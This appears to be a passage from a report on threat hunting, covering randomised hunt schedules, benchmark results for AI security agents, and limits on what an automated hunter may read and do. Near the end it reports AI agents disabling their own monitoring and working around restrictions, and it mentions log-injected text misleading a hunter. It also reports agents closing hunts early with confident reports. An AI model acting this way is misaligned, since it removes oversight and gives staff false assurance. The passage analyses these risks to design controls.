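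Yoder and colleagues turned what they had learned into a checklist. A company first inventories its devices, including forgotten ones, and then runs nine hunts. Each hunt is a bounded task that someone else has already designed, with its own data sources. One looks for appliances that contact unfamiliar internet addresses, another for appliances that log in to Windows computers, and another for unexplained copies of sensitive virtual machines. The hunts look for behaviour because the intruders never used the same web domain against two known victims, so a list of domains from one victim would not have helped the next.

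Volt Typhoon, another group with Chinese state backing, is harder to search for because it relies mainly on the victims' own administrative tools. CISA (2024) warns that the group is breaking into American critical infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt that infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. A joint advisory from the US National Security Agency and its partners reports that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years (NSA, 2024).

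Five years is enough for 60 monthly hunts. If each had even a 5% independent chance of finding the group, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%. Some victims may have been unlucky, but more likely they rarely hunted or their hunts kept missing the group for the same reason. A group waiting for a crisis also has little reason to do anything conspicuous in the meantime. Repeating the same hunt for longer is therefore a poor defence, and a company needs to vary both when it looks and what it looks for.

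### Choosing when to look

Researchers at the security company RSA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *FlipIt*, a mathematical game about the timing of defence (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012). RSA had suffered a targeted attack in 2011, which the Cyber Safety Review Board says industry researchers link to Storm-0558. In the game, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server. Either can take control at any moment, at a cost, but neither can see who has control until they move. Each wants to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible while spending as little as possible on moves.

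Suppose the company takes back its payroll server every 30 days by wiping it, reinstalling everything and changing the passwords. An intruder who learns the schedule can break in again a few minutes after each reset and hold the server for almost the whole month.

The company could instead reset the server at random, with a one in 30 chance each day. Resets would still be 30 days apart on average, but knowing the date of the last one would not help the intruder predict the next. If the intruder breaks in once every 30 days, the chance of still holding the server t days after a break-in is about e^(−t/30). Averaged over the 30 days, that is 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

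| The company's schedule | Intruder's share of the time without knowing the schedule | Intruder's share after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days, from a random starting date | 50% | Almost 100% |
| At random, every 30 days on average | 63% | 63% |

Random resets are less efficient than evenly spaced ones, which accounts for the difference between 50% and 63%, because they sometimes come so close together that one is wasted and sometimes leave a long gap. van Dijk and colleagues proved that evenly spaced moves from a random starting point are better than other random spacings at the same average rate if the opponent gets no information during the game. The random schedule is better when the intruder can watch. That is a realistic concern, since one BRICKSTORM intruder installed a new copy of the program after the victim had begun investigating.

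A random schedule doesn't need an agent. A short program can draw a random number each morning and start the work if the number is one. This is safer than filling in a calendar with random dates in advance, because an intruder who can read the calendar will know them all.

The game also shows that resetting often enough can deter an intruder. When resets come at random every 30 days on average, a break-in gives the intruder at most 30 days of control on average. If the effort of breaking in is equivalent to 20 days of control, breaking in is still worthwhile. If the company resets the server every 15 days on average, it isn't, and a rational intruder gives up. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that this only works for a defender whose moves take little effort. Resetting one server can be easy, but wiping 4,000 computers twice a month is impractical, which is one reason to hunt.

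A hunt is weaker than a move in the game, because the company regains control only if the hunt finds the intruder. If each hunt has a 60% chance of success, randomly timed hunts that average one every 30 days remove an intruder after 50 days on average. If the hunts can't detect the intruder's method, they never remove the intruder, however well the company times them.

### Choosing what to look for next

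*FlipIt* has one resource and one kind of move. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, which is closer to a company with hundreds of servers. But real intruders also change their methods. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in June 2023, Storm-0558 almost immediately began using phishing to try to get back into the same mailboxes. The copy of BRICKSTORM that appeared during the investigation had a timer that stopped it from contacting its controllers until a date months away, so a hunt for suspicious connections before then would have found none from it.

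A company can randomise what it searches for as well as when. Suppose it knows four ways an intruder could restart a malicious program after a reboot, and has a separate search for each with a 60% chance of success. If it always searches for scheduled tasks, one of the four methods, it will miss an intruder who uses any of the other three. If a person or a program picks one of the four searches at random each month, every method has a 15% chance of being discovered per hunt, and about an 86% chance over a year.

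Random selection doesn't help against a fifth method that isn't on the list. Someone has to notice that the list is incomplete, and most organisations rely on others for that. After Storm-0558, CISA told US agencies what to look for in their mailbox logs. The BRICKSTORM checklist did the same for other companies, but someone had to find the early cases without it. It came out six months after Mandiant began investigating the intrusions, and by then the intruders had been in the average victim's network for more than a year.

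The company can schedule the search for new ideas. Every three months, a hunter or a language model could have two days to write five hypotheses about methods the company has never searched for, using recent changes to its systems as well as outside reports. The task would have a clear end, but possibly none of the five would be useful. Friendly attackers could test the hypotheses by using a method that isn't on the company's list.

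After Microsoft discovered the forged tokens, it divided up a related problem, which was how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It wrote 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and assigned teams to investigate each one. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

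## How well AI systems hunt with and without guidance

The company based its calendar on the assumption that a good hunt finds the intruder it is looking for 60% of the time. Before the company hands its hunts to an AI system, it needs to know how often that system would succeed. In recent tests, AI systems have scored from under 4% to over 90%. One of the largest differences between the tests is how much an agent learns about the attack before it starts searching.

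### Answering set questions

*Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) announced Cisco's open benchmark for security agents on 2 December. The benchmark covers attacking systems, investigating intrusions and repairing software. The investigation part has 37 scenarios with 325 scored questions, in which agents search Windows telemetry, reconstruct what an intruder did and in what order, and analyse phishing campaigns. Cisco tested 28 models, and *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best at investigation, with 76.6%. On the questions about hunting in Windows telemetry, which are closest to the company's problem, even the most capable systems got only 64.3% right.

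The model GPT-6 Cyber led the attack tasks, solving 78.9% of the hacking puzzles. The results are weak evidence that attacking and hunting are unrelated skills, because seven of the eight best investigators have no attack score. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), explains that some models refuse attack tasks for safety reasons and that these models often did best at investigating. The scores run to 10 November and leave out any model Cisco tested later.

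A set question contains a lot of information that a hunter would otherwise have to find. Suppose someone asks an agent which program the intruder's scheduled task started on the payroll server. The agent now knows that there is an intruder, that the intruder created a task, and which of 4,000 computers to search. The company's hunter began with none of this information. A set question also has an answer, so the agent never has to conclude that nothing happened.

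*ExCyTIn-Bench* is an older test of the same kind. It draws its questions from a graph of how the evidence connects in logs from several attacks simulated in a Microsoft Azure environment. An agent may have to follow several connections to reach an answer, much as the hunter went from the odd task to the sales laptop. The best model earned a reward of 0.606. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) contrasts this task with one in which an agent receives an alert, which may come from harmless activity, and has to decide whether to dismiss it.

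### Remembering the answers

A model can also answer a set question correctly because it has seen the answer before. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on Boss of the SOC, a competition for security analysts that Splunk made public in 2017. Contestants search the telemetry of an invented company to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The 31 scored questions are worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the agent gets a hint and loses points for it. Because 23 of the questions build on earlier ones, the agent also sees those earlier questions with their correct answers.

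Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. When Kassianik and colleagues gave it only the questions, without telemetry or any other tools, it still earned 50.0%.

| Model | Question only | No telemetry, but with earlier answers | With telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
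| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

The middle column is the fairest comparison, because the agents with telemetry also saw the earlier answers. Access to the telemetry added about 19 points to Opus 4.8's score and about 68 to Fable 5's. Fable 5 came only fourth with telemetry, but its larger gain makes its score much better evidence than Opus 4.8's that a model can investigate. Opus 4.8 may have been able to find the answers it already knew, but the test can't show whether it would have.

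Kassianik and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with the answers having appeared in the models' training data, but not proof of how it arose. Some answers may be easy to guess, but that alone would hardly explain why GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% from the questions and Fable 5 only 14.6%. Fable 5 may, however, guess less often.

The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to memory. Kassianik and colleagues ran the three GPT-5.6 models again after their account had passed an identity check at OpenAI. Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8% and Terra from 92.1% to 77.9%. The researchers don't attribute the drops to the check, since the date and OpenAI's systems may also have changed. Because a model's score can fall by about 13 points between two runs, a five-point difference is a weak reason for a company to choose one model over another.

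The researchers recommend private tests and fresh incidents. A company that plants attacks in its own telemetry already has both, because no model can have been trained on those attacks.

### Searching from a weak lead

*APTInvestBench* (September 2026) is a benchmark that puts agents in roughly the position of the hunter who has just noticed the odd task on the payroll server. The agents receive unverified leads, investigate, and submit a report that cites individual records as evidence for each of the attacker's actions. An action counts as recoverable if the available logs contain enough evidence of it.

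On average, eleven models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the recoverable actions, but the records they cited supported only 25.0%. More than four in ten of the actions for which an agent retrieved enough evidence therefore lacked proper support in its report. Better searching would not close this gap, because the agent has already retrieved the right records and either doesn't recognise them or doesn't cite them.

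The benchmark also tests agents with only the records from individual computers instead of the full telemetry. Average coverage fell by 1.6 percentage points, but the agents no longer gave enough evidence for 35.5% of the actions they had covered before, even though the evidence was still there. Presumably they covered other actions instead, which kept the average from falling further. A company that tests an agent with planted attacks and then changes its logging should therefore repeat the test, even if it has lost no important records.

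### Searching without a lead

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) also removes the leads. It uses recordings of 106 real attack procedures. For each test, a simulator combines some of these into a campaign, shifts their times and disguises the names in them, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memory. It then places them in a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The agent can search the database with up to 50 queries, which it writes itself, and has to flag the exact time of every malicious event. It gets no questions to answer, although Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* says it gets a briefing on the threat.

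Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models in the paper, but on average it flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events. No model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every tactic, which is ATT&CK's term for an attacker's broad aim, such as stealing passwords or collecting files. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold on five of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not reach it on any.

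Simbian, which produced the benchmark, reported a far higher number in its press release, saying that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports 63% for the model's best tactic and 25% for Collection. Black Hat MEA gives both kinds of score for Opus 4.6, a coverage of 0.46 and 4.49% of events. The 4.49% comes from a larger round of tests with 11 models, which probably explains why it differs slightly from 3.8%.

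The 3.8% is the share of all malicious events found, so a step that leaves 900 records counts 900 times, while the 46% gives every tactic equal weight. The 46% also seems to count distinct pieces of evidence, so one correct flag may cover many similar records. Simbian's release gives no formula, but if the 46% were based on the share of records found and Collection was the model's worst tactic, the model would have found at least 25% of the records in every tactic, and its share of the total could hardly be as low as 4%.

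An invented attack shows how one result can produce both numbers:

| Tactic | Malicious records | Records flagged | Pieces of evidence | Pieces with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords | 900 | 9 | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| Surviving a reboot | 60 | 15 | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Collecting files | 40 | 14 | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Overall | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 14 | Average of the three tactics: 46% |

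Neither number measures the chance that a hunt finds an intruder who is there, which is what the company most wants to know. The benchmark's headline figure is compatible with very different values of that chance. Suppose the intruder created 20 tasks, any one of which would reveal the intrusion, and the agent has a 3.8% chance of flagging each. If those chances are independent, the agent will flag at least one task about 54% of the time. If it always flags either all 20 or none, it will find the intruder only 3.8% of the time.

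Both scores are also kinds of recall, so neither falls when an agent flags harmless events. An agent with 46% recall might be useful if it raised ten false alarms per hunt but useless if it raised 10,000.

The answer key is another weakness. Chona and colleagues used Sigma rules, detection rules in a format that many security products can use, to help decide which events were malicious. A simple program that ran the same rules would presumably score close to 100%, while an agent that noticed something malicious outside the rules would get no credit. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these models are poor at finding known patterns in a large database with 50 queries, but weak evidence about how well they find an intruder whom no rule describes.

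Simbian also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI agents for threat hunting, and its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the paper's three authors. In its press release, Simbian argues that models need a "sophisticated harness", meaning software that gives them background on the company they are searching and organises their searches. It also claims 95% accuracy for its own work in customers' systems but doesn't explain what that percentage measures. If Simbian published its product's score on its own benchmark, customers could compare it with the plain models.

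In MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, Kumar predicted from the results that language models would keep getting better at attacks "but not at defense". The benchmark tested models available in April, so it can't support that forecast.

### Stopping too early

Some agents in Simbian's test stopped before they had used their 50 queries. According to Jacobs, mid-priced models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at about 2% of the events, and often stopped because they judged the task complete. An agent given a set question can stop once it has an answer to submit. In an open hunt, the telemetry doesn't show how many malicious events there are, so an agent that has found three can't tell whether it has found all of them or only a small fraction.

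Stopping early is a serious fault in a hunter because its report may look the same as a thorough one. If the agent finds nothing in eight queries and reports no sign of an intruder, the company may lower its estimate of the danger as though all 50 queries had found nothing. The report should at least state how many queries the agent ran and why it stopped.

The company could have a separate program decide when the model stops. The program would keep sending the model back to work until it had used all its queries or searched the records of every server. That would prevent the worst cases, but more searching does not always help. Kassianik and colleagues used completed runs to work out what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80 per task, both on Splunk's questions and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

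| Model | Points gained on hacking challenges by spending more than $0.80 | Points gained on Splunk's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The researchers conclude that extra money helps attackers more reliably than defenders. They argue that an attacker who fails can try again, whereas an investigator who has overlooked the important field tends to spend the extra money on more searches that also miss it. The first two rows fit this well, but GPT-5.5 gained more on Splunk's questions than on hacking. So did DeepSeek v4 Pro, although its hacking runs were limited to $0.75 and so could not show any gain. Opus 4.8 had already earned 91.3% of Splunk's points for $0.80 or less per question, so it had little left to gain.

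A more direct test supports the researchers. They ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on Splunk's questions twice, with limits of $2.10 and $4.20. With the higher limit, it made 4,938 tool calls instead of 4,450, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 calls, though memory may have saved it some searching.

So a program that keeps an agent working should also make it look somewhere new. It could list the servers and kinds of record that the agent hadn't queried, or start a second agent that hadn't seen the first one's conclusions. Cheap models make repeated attempts affordable. In Simbian's larger round, a run with Opus 4.6 cost $17.98 and found 4.49% of the events, while a run with Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.19 and found 1.44%. The company could run Gemini 3 Flash 94 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, but the extra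 runs would be worth paying for only if they found different events.

### Following alerts and missing silent changes

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents notice what alerts miss on a single computer. To keep the attacks realistic, they studied the alerts and weaknesses of 372 servers that real intruders had compromised. They then set up ten cloud servers, broke into each over a network, and saved a copy of its disk. On each server, 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could raise an alert, and the rest only left changes to files and settings that raised no alert.

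Each agent received the disk, the alerts and the results of automatic checks for outdated software and unsafe settings. It had to report what the intruder had done and how to repair the damage. Three language models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints. For each problem, an agent could earn credit for finding it, for giving enough evidence and for identifying the cause. A security expert graded a sample without seeing the models' grades, and the expert's grades closely matched theirs.

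Of the 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest detection score, 79.0%. That average covers only nine of the ten servers, because the model refused to investigate a self-spreading program on the other one. Opus 4.6 scored 78.2% across all ten. No model found and fixed everything on any server.

Wang and colleagues found that the agents handled the problems behind the alerts well but rarely searched the rest of the disk. The scores reflect this. Models averaged 75.4% on malicious programs, files and network addresses, which tend to set off alerts. They averaged 58.8% on persistence mechanisms, such as the scheduled task on the payroll server, which let an intruder's program survive a reboot or a clean-up. The comparison is indirect, because some persistence mechanisms also raise alerts.

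The researchers also ran an ordinary scanner on the same disks. It compares files with a database of known malware, software versions with a list of known weaknesses, and settings with a fixed set of rules.

| What there was to find | Scanner | Average of 23 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs, files and addresses | 43.6% | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| Persistence mechanisms | 2.1% | 58.8% | 79.0% |
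| Unsafe settings | 20.7% | 69.1% | 84.2% |
| Known software weaknesses | 50.0% | 63.3% | 86.7% |

The models' advantage is largest for persistence. A new scheduled task or an extra login key can look ordinary, and scanners have no list of known bad ones to check it against. A model can detect, for example, that the task runs a file that appeared a minute after the break-in.

The comparison favors the models, however, because they also received the alerts and the results of the automatic checks, while the scanner had only the disk. Even so, four of the 23 models scored below the scanner on known software weaknesses. A company that uses an agent should still run the cheap scan and compare its results with the agent's.

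The agents also knew from the start that someone had broken into the server. The company's hunter has to search 400 servers for a single compromised one, and there may not be one. An agent that reports something suspicious on every disk could do well in this test but waste the hunter's time with false alarms in a real hunt.

### The same model with and without a procedure

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of guidance, which requires changing only the instructions while keeping the model, data and scoring the same. Wang and colleagues did this in a second experiment. They wrote down the routine an experienced response team follows to investigate a break-in and plan repairs, added report templates, and gave both to several of the models. The procedure contained general advice but none of the answers for the ten servers.

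Guidance helped a great deal in some cases. Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its score for planning their removal rose from 49% to 75%. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. Opus 4.7 evidently could already find most of these mechanisms but needed to be told where to look.

The planning gains are harder to interpret than the detection gains. Graders give credit for complete plans, and a template with a heading for changing stolen passwords prompts a model to mention that step. The model may therefore score higher without understanding the intrusion any better. Following a template is less likely to earn credit for a hidden task, because the model has to find the task and cite evidence for it.

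The procedure hurt one model, GLM-5.1, whose detection score fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks left traces outside the procedure's categories, and that the model stopped after working through the categories. If so, written guidance can make a model stop searching too early. The government hunters who complained about their checklists had a similar problem, but they could ignore items that made no sense. A company could reduce the risk by having one agent work through the procedure and then giving a second agent a fixed number of searches for anything the procedure leaves out.

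A larger study also favours structure. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CyberTeam, a benchmark with 30 kinds of task and more than 450,000 examples. It arranges the tasks in a chain, from identifying the attacker to recommending repairs, so that each can use the results of earlier ones. It prescribes operations for each task, such as extracting names from a text, looking up documents or writing a summary, but the model still chooses which tasks to do at each stage.

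The structured workflow was compared with three freer ways of prompting a model: showing it five or ten solved examples, asking it to think step by step, and asking it to explore several lines of reasoning and choose the best. In the published results for the final tasks, the workflow did better with all 11 models. The difference was sometimes small, as when GPT-5.1 recommended a response plan and scored 92.7% with the workflow and 90.5% with step-by-step thinking. On matching a threat to the right security advisories, it scored 93.6% with the workflow and 85.5% with the best of the freer methods. Its gain was over 20% on putting the events of an attack in order, and smaller on self-contained tasks such as recognising that an intruder had gained extra privileges.

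Part of the gain may come from the information the model looked up rather than from the workflow's structure. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.1 wrote a generic plan for dealing with the LockBit ransomware when it reasoned step by step. With the workflow, it looked up a government advisory on LockBit and wrote a specific plan. It might have done as well without the workflow if it had been given the same advisory.

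CyberTeam also doesn't test searching, despite the word "hunting" in the paper's title, because its tasks start from written material about threats. One sample input describes how a computer contacted a suspicious address after an employee opened an infected attachment, and how the attacker then stole passwords and moved to other machines. Somebody has already done the hunt and written up the findings. The results are more relevant to the steps before and after a search, such as turning a threat report into a hypothesis or a finding into a repair plan.

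Another experiment in the paper points to a risk in those steps. When Meng and colleagues randomly changed about 10% of the characters or words in the input, scores fell by less than five percent. When they reworded the text to change its meaning slightly, scores fell much further, even with the workflow. A well-written threat report that is subtly wrong may therefore mislead a model more than one full of typing errors.

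SherAgent's success with a restricted model supports the same conclusion as these two studies, though it too differed from the system it was compared with in more than how much freedom the model had. Together, the three results make a reasonable case that structure helps current models with work whose steps people already understand. None of them shows that structure helps a model find an intruder in a large body of telemetry without an alert.

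### Comparing the scores

Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% on Splunk's questions, while Opus 4.6 scored 3.8% in Simbian's database. This 90-point gap doesn't show how much the guidance in Splunk's questions helps, because almost everything else about the two tests is different too.

| Test | What the agent starts with | What earns a point | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-ACE, investigation part | A question about an attack | A correct answer | 76.6% |
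| Kassianik and colleagues | A question, often with earlier answers | A correct answer, less the cost of hints | 93.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | A compromised disk and some alerts | A problem found, supported and explained | 79.0% |
| Chona and colleagues | A database and a briefing | The exact time of a malicious event | 3.8% |

In Splunk's competition, an agent can answer a question about a ransomware infection after finding one record, but it might have to flag hundreds to get full marks for the same infection in Simbian's test. If agents in Splunk's competition had to report the time of every malicious event, Opus 4.8's score would probably fall sharply, even with the same guidance. The two tests also used different models, and one test is nine years old while the other disguises its data.

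The scores are also an imperfect guide to how well products perform. Google's hunting agent writes its own questions and then answers them, so its success depends on how good those questions are. A test that supplies the questions doesn't measure how well an agent writes them.

Researchers could test the effect of guidance directly by using one model and one set of planted attacks and varying only what the agent receives: the telemetry alone, or the telemetry with a hypothesis like the one about scheduled tasks, a list of questions, or a complete procedure. They would score every hunt on the same measures: whether the agent discovered the intruder, how many of the intruder's actions it found and how many innocent events it flagged. Some of the databases should contain no intruder. Simbian's test used 26 campaigns, and at $17.98 a run, three runs of each under all four conditions would cost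 about $5,600.

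## Setting the limits of an automated hunter

Suppose the company with 4,000 computers lets an AI system hunt for stolen administrator accounts. Its head of security has to decide what the system may read, how long it may work, what it may keep in memory and whether it may act against an intruder it finds. Each limit prevents some harm but also makes it easier for some intruders to escape.

### Which records it may read

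The hunt for scheduled tasks starts with records of new tasks and logins from 400 servers. If the system can read nothing else, it can't look through anyone's browsing or email. But the odd task on the payroll server led back to a laptop in the sales department, and a system restricted to server records would have found the laptop's name but couldn't have traced the task any further. This limit helps intruders who work from ordinary employees' computers and connect to the servers only briefly.

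Reading everything also puts people's privacy at risk. Telemetry from 4,000 computers shows which websites people visit, when they work and what they call their files, so it can reveal that someone is ill or looking for another job. If an outside firm runs the model, the company is also sending that firm these records. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which security teams raised data leakage as one of their worries.

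A hunter that sees everything is also a valuable target, because anyone who takes over its account can look up which administrators use which servers, which machines send no records and what the company has already hunted for. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) warns that companies give AI agents far-reaching access to sensitive data and security tools, and recommends least privilege, giving each agent only the access its work requires. Security chiefs seem to recognise the danger. In a survey of 600 of them by the security company Trellix, AI agents came up as an insider risk at 95% of companies (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*).

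The company could widen access only as the evidence requires. The system would start with the servers. If a record pointed to a particular laptop, a separate program would check that the record existed, then give the system access to that laptop's telemetry for the relevant week. To find other installations of the remote-control program, the system could request the names of computers with the same file, without seeing anything else on them. The company could also replace employees' names with codes. The codes would have to stay the same across searches and show each person's job, or the system couldn't tell that a payroll administrator has no obvious reason to log in from a sales laptop.

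Even a system with permission to read every record will miss devices that send none. In Crowley (2026), *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, only 45% of respondents said their security teams fully or partially monitor equipment other than conventional computers. A hunt for stolen accounts also depends on records of user account activity. Maxim Deweerdt, an expert quoted in the survey report, says most teams he works with have carefully planned their coverage of computers but merely assumed their coverage of user accounts.

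### How far back and how many searches

A 30-day window leaves less data to search and exposes less of employees' past. It also misses conspicuous activity from before the window, and the BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Instead of opening 400 days of full telemetry, the company could keep a summary of every computer each account has logged in from and the date of the first login. If the payroll administrator's account first connected from the sales laptop 200 days ago, the summary would show it without revealing what anyone did on the laptop. The summary would not expose an intruder who had used only the administrator's own desktop.

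A limit on searches stops a malfunctioning system from running up a bill or slowing down the software that checks detection rules. *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (Gibson, 2026) lists unpredictable AI costs among the most common barriers to investment.

How the system divides its searches among tasks can matter as much as how many it gets. Suppose it has 100 searches and 66 odd tasks to check. If it runs four searches on each task before starting the next, it will check only 25 tasks and miss an intruder whose task is 26th on the list. If it must first run one search on every task, it will have 34 left, enough to run four more on each of the eight most suspicious. An intruder could still use up the searches by creating dozens of odd but harmless tasks, so a hunt that runs out should go to a person. Some models stop early, so the company should set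 a minimum number of searches as well as a maximum.

Dropzone AI sells a hunter with this kind of time limit. According to Help Net Security's *Dropzone AI releases autonomous Threat Hunting agent for continuous SOC detection*, the user picks one of more than 250 prepared hunts or describes a new one, and the agent searches for 60 to 90 minutes. In one hunt it reduced 464,000 events to nine findings, and one bad filter could have discarded the intruder's events. The agent records every filter and the reason for it, so a reviewer can check a few events from each discarded group.

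### New hypotheses and memory

While checking scheduled tasks, the system might notice that a former supplier's account logged in last night. Under the strictest rule, it would mention the login in its report and continue checking scheduled tasks. This keeps the hunt on its original question and stops the system from finding reasons to read more people's records. But if the hunt runs on a Friday night, an intruder could keep using the supplier's account until someone looks into the login on Monday.

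A system that can freely open new hunts can multiply its work. If every hunt opens two more, one hunt becomes 63 after five rounds. The company could let the system start one extra hunt immediately, with its own budget, and forbid that hunt from opening any others. Further ideas would go on the programme's list for a person to rank. Dropzone's product allows more than this. Another of its agents detects emerging threats, writes new hunts and passes them directly to the hunter, so a weakness announced on Sunday night can lead to a finished report by Monday morning. Outside news triggers these hunts, rather than the results of the hunter's earlier ones, so their number is easier to predict.

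The company also has to decide what the system remembers. If it forgets everything after each hunt, it accumulates no private data and can't carry a mistake into the next hunt. But an intruder who logs in from an unfamiliar computer once every two months will look like a small exception each time, and only a hunter with notes from earlier hunts is likely to connect the logins.

Written case notes that people can read and correct seem better than either extreme. The riskiest notes are those that mark something as harmless, such as the software-deployment accounts, because they can cause every later hunt to miss an intruder. Each such note should cite its evidence, name the person who confirmed it, and expire after perhaps 90 days so that someone has to check again.

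### Why acting needs its own decision

A mistaken search wastes a few seconds of computing and perhaps a few minutes of somebody's time, but wrongly disabling an account can stop a business. For example, if the system disables the payroll database account on payday because of a task that turns out to be harmless, the company can't pay its staff that day.

The company can work out when acting at once is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that the intrusion is real, B the damage that acting now would prevent compared with waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting by mistake. Acting immediately is better when

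p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p being greater than C / (B + C). Suppose a person could look at the evidence within an hour, and an intruder would do $50,000 of damage in that time. (These figures are invented.) If wrongly disabling the payroll account costs $200,000, the system should act alone only when it is more than 80% sure. If wrongly disconnecting the sales laptop costs $500, about 1% is enough.

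Giving the system a single level of autonomy for all actions would therefore be a mistake. A hunter that is right a third of the time can reasonably search without restriction and perhaps disconnect a laptop, but it should not change the payroll account. Acting early also warns the intruder, a drawback the formula leaves out. In the payroll case, disabling the stolen account as soon as the odd task appeared would have alerted the intruder before the company had learned about the server with the product designs.

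If the system may not act at all, the company is most exposed when an intruder is about to do serious damage and nobody is at work. It can reduce this risk by having someone on call, or by approving a short list of actions that cause little disruption and are easy to undo. A separate response program would have permission to carry them out. The hunter would send it a request with the evidence, and the program would reject any action not on the list.

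The company should enforce these limits outside the model. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models working around restrictions, for example to reach data that required a fee. Neither disclosure concerned a hunting system. An account that cannot open mailboxes is a stronger limit than an instruction not to read them. For the same reason, the log database should count the searches, and the hunter should have no way to edit the record of what it did.

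### Who reviews the hunter

The reviewer should be someone who could have done the hunt. Crowley's survey found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow, and it warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". A respondent to another SANS survey (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*) fears that teams that stop practising their skills won't be able to cope when the AI fails. The company could guard against this by having its staff run a few hunts a year themselves.

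Requiring a person to check every finding prevents many bad decisions, but an intruder can keep working while findings wait for review. A system that ran 90-minute hunts around the clock would complete 16 a day. If each hunt produced nine findings and each finding took ten minutes to check, the reviews would take 24 hours of staff time a day. The company should therefore limit the number of hunts to what its staff can review, even if it can afford the computing for more.

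Reviewers should also look for false accusations, which usually come to light when the accused person or a colleague explains what happened. The payroll administrator would have been easy to accuse because her account created the task, but she was the victim. Reports should say that someone used her account from the sales laptop, which the records show, and not that she created the task. The company should also track how many findings people reject and whether the rejected findings mostly concern the same employees, such as those who work at night.

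When an automated hunter confidently closes an unfinished hunt, nobody complains, so the reviewer has to compare the report with the log of searches. If the plan had eight questions and the log has queries for only five, or if the conclusion covers 400 servers and 20 of them sent no records, the hunt is unfinished. A program can make both comparisons. An intruder can also mislead the hunter by writing text into the logs, and the usual sign is a conclusion that the other records don't support.

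Few teams look for missed intruders systematically. In Bromiley's survey, about two-thirds of practitioners said an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year, but only 25% of teams track recall and 17% formally track the rate of false alarms. The most common measure of success, at 45%, is time and money saved, and a tool that closes hunts too early would do well on that measure. However, 41% run AI analyses in parallel with their traditional systems, which can expose an intruder the AI missed if the older system catches it.

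### What organisations allow now

Companies that sell security products paid for most of the 2026 surveys on autonomy. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports Darktrace's own survey, and Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) covers 100 security chiefs. *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026) introduces a survey of more than 450 security leaders in four countries that Torq ran with Sapio Research. THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Kai. The survey that Gibson and Palmer describe came from Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence. Bromiley's survey is from SANS, but he works for the security company Prophet Security, and another security company, Backslash, distributes a copy.

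| Survey | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| Darktrace | 14% let AI take some remedial action alone; 70% require a person's approval; 13% let AI only recommend |
| Kai, in THE Journal | 32% allow automated fixes without approval |
| Torq | 92% are confident in AI for containing an attack; 37% use it for that |
| Strike48 | 84% think agents should do first-level analysts' work; 22% are ready to automate it fully |
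| Flashpoint, in Gibson | 25% use AI agents in production; 20% are piloting them |
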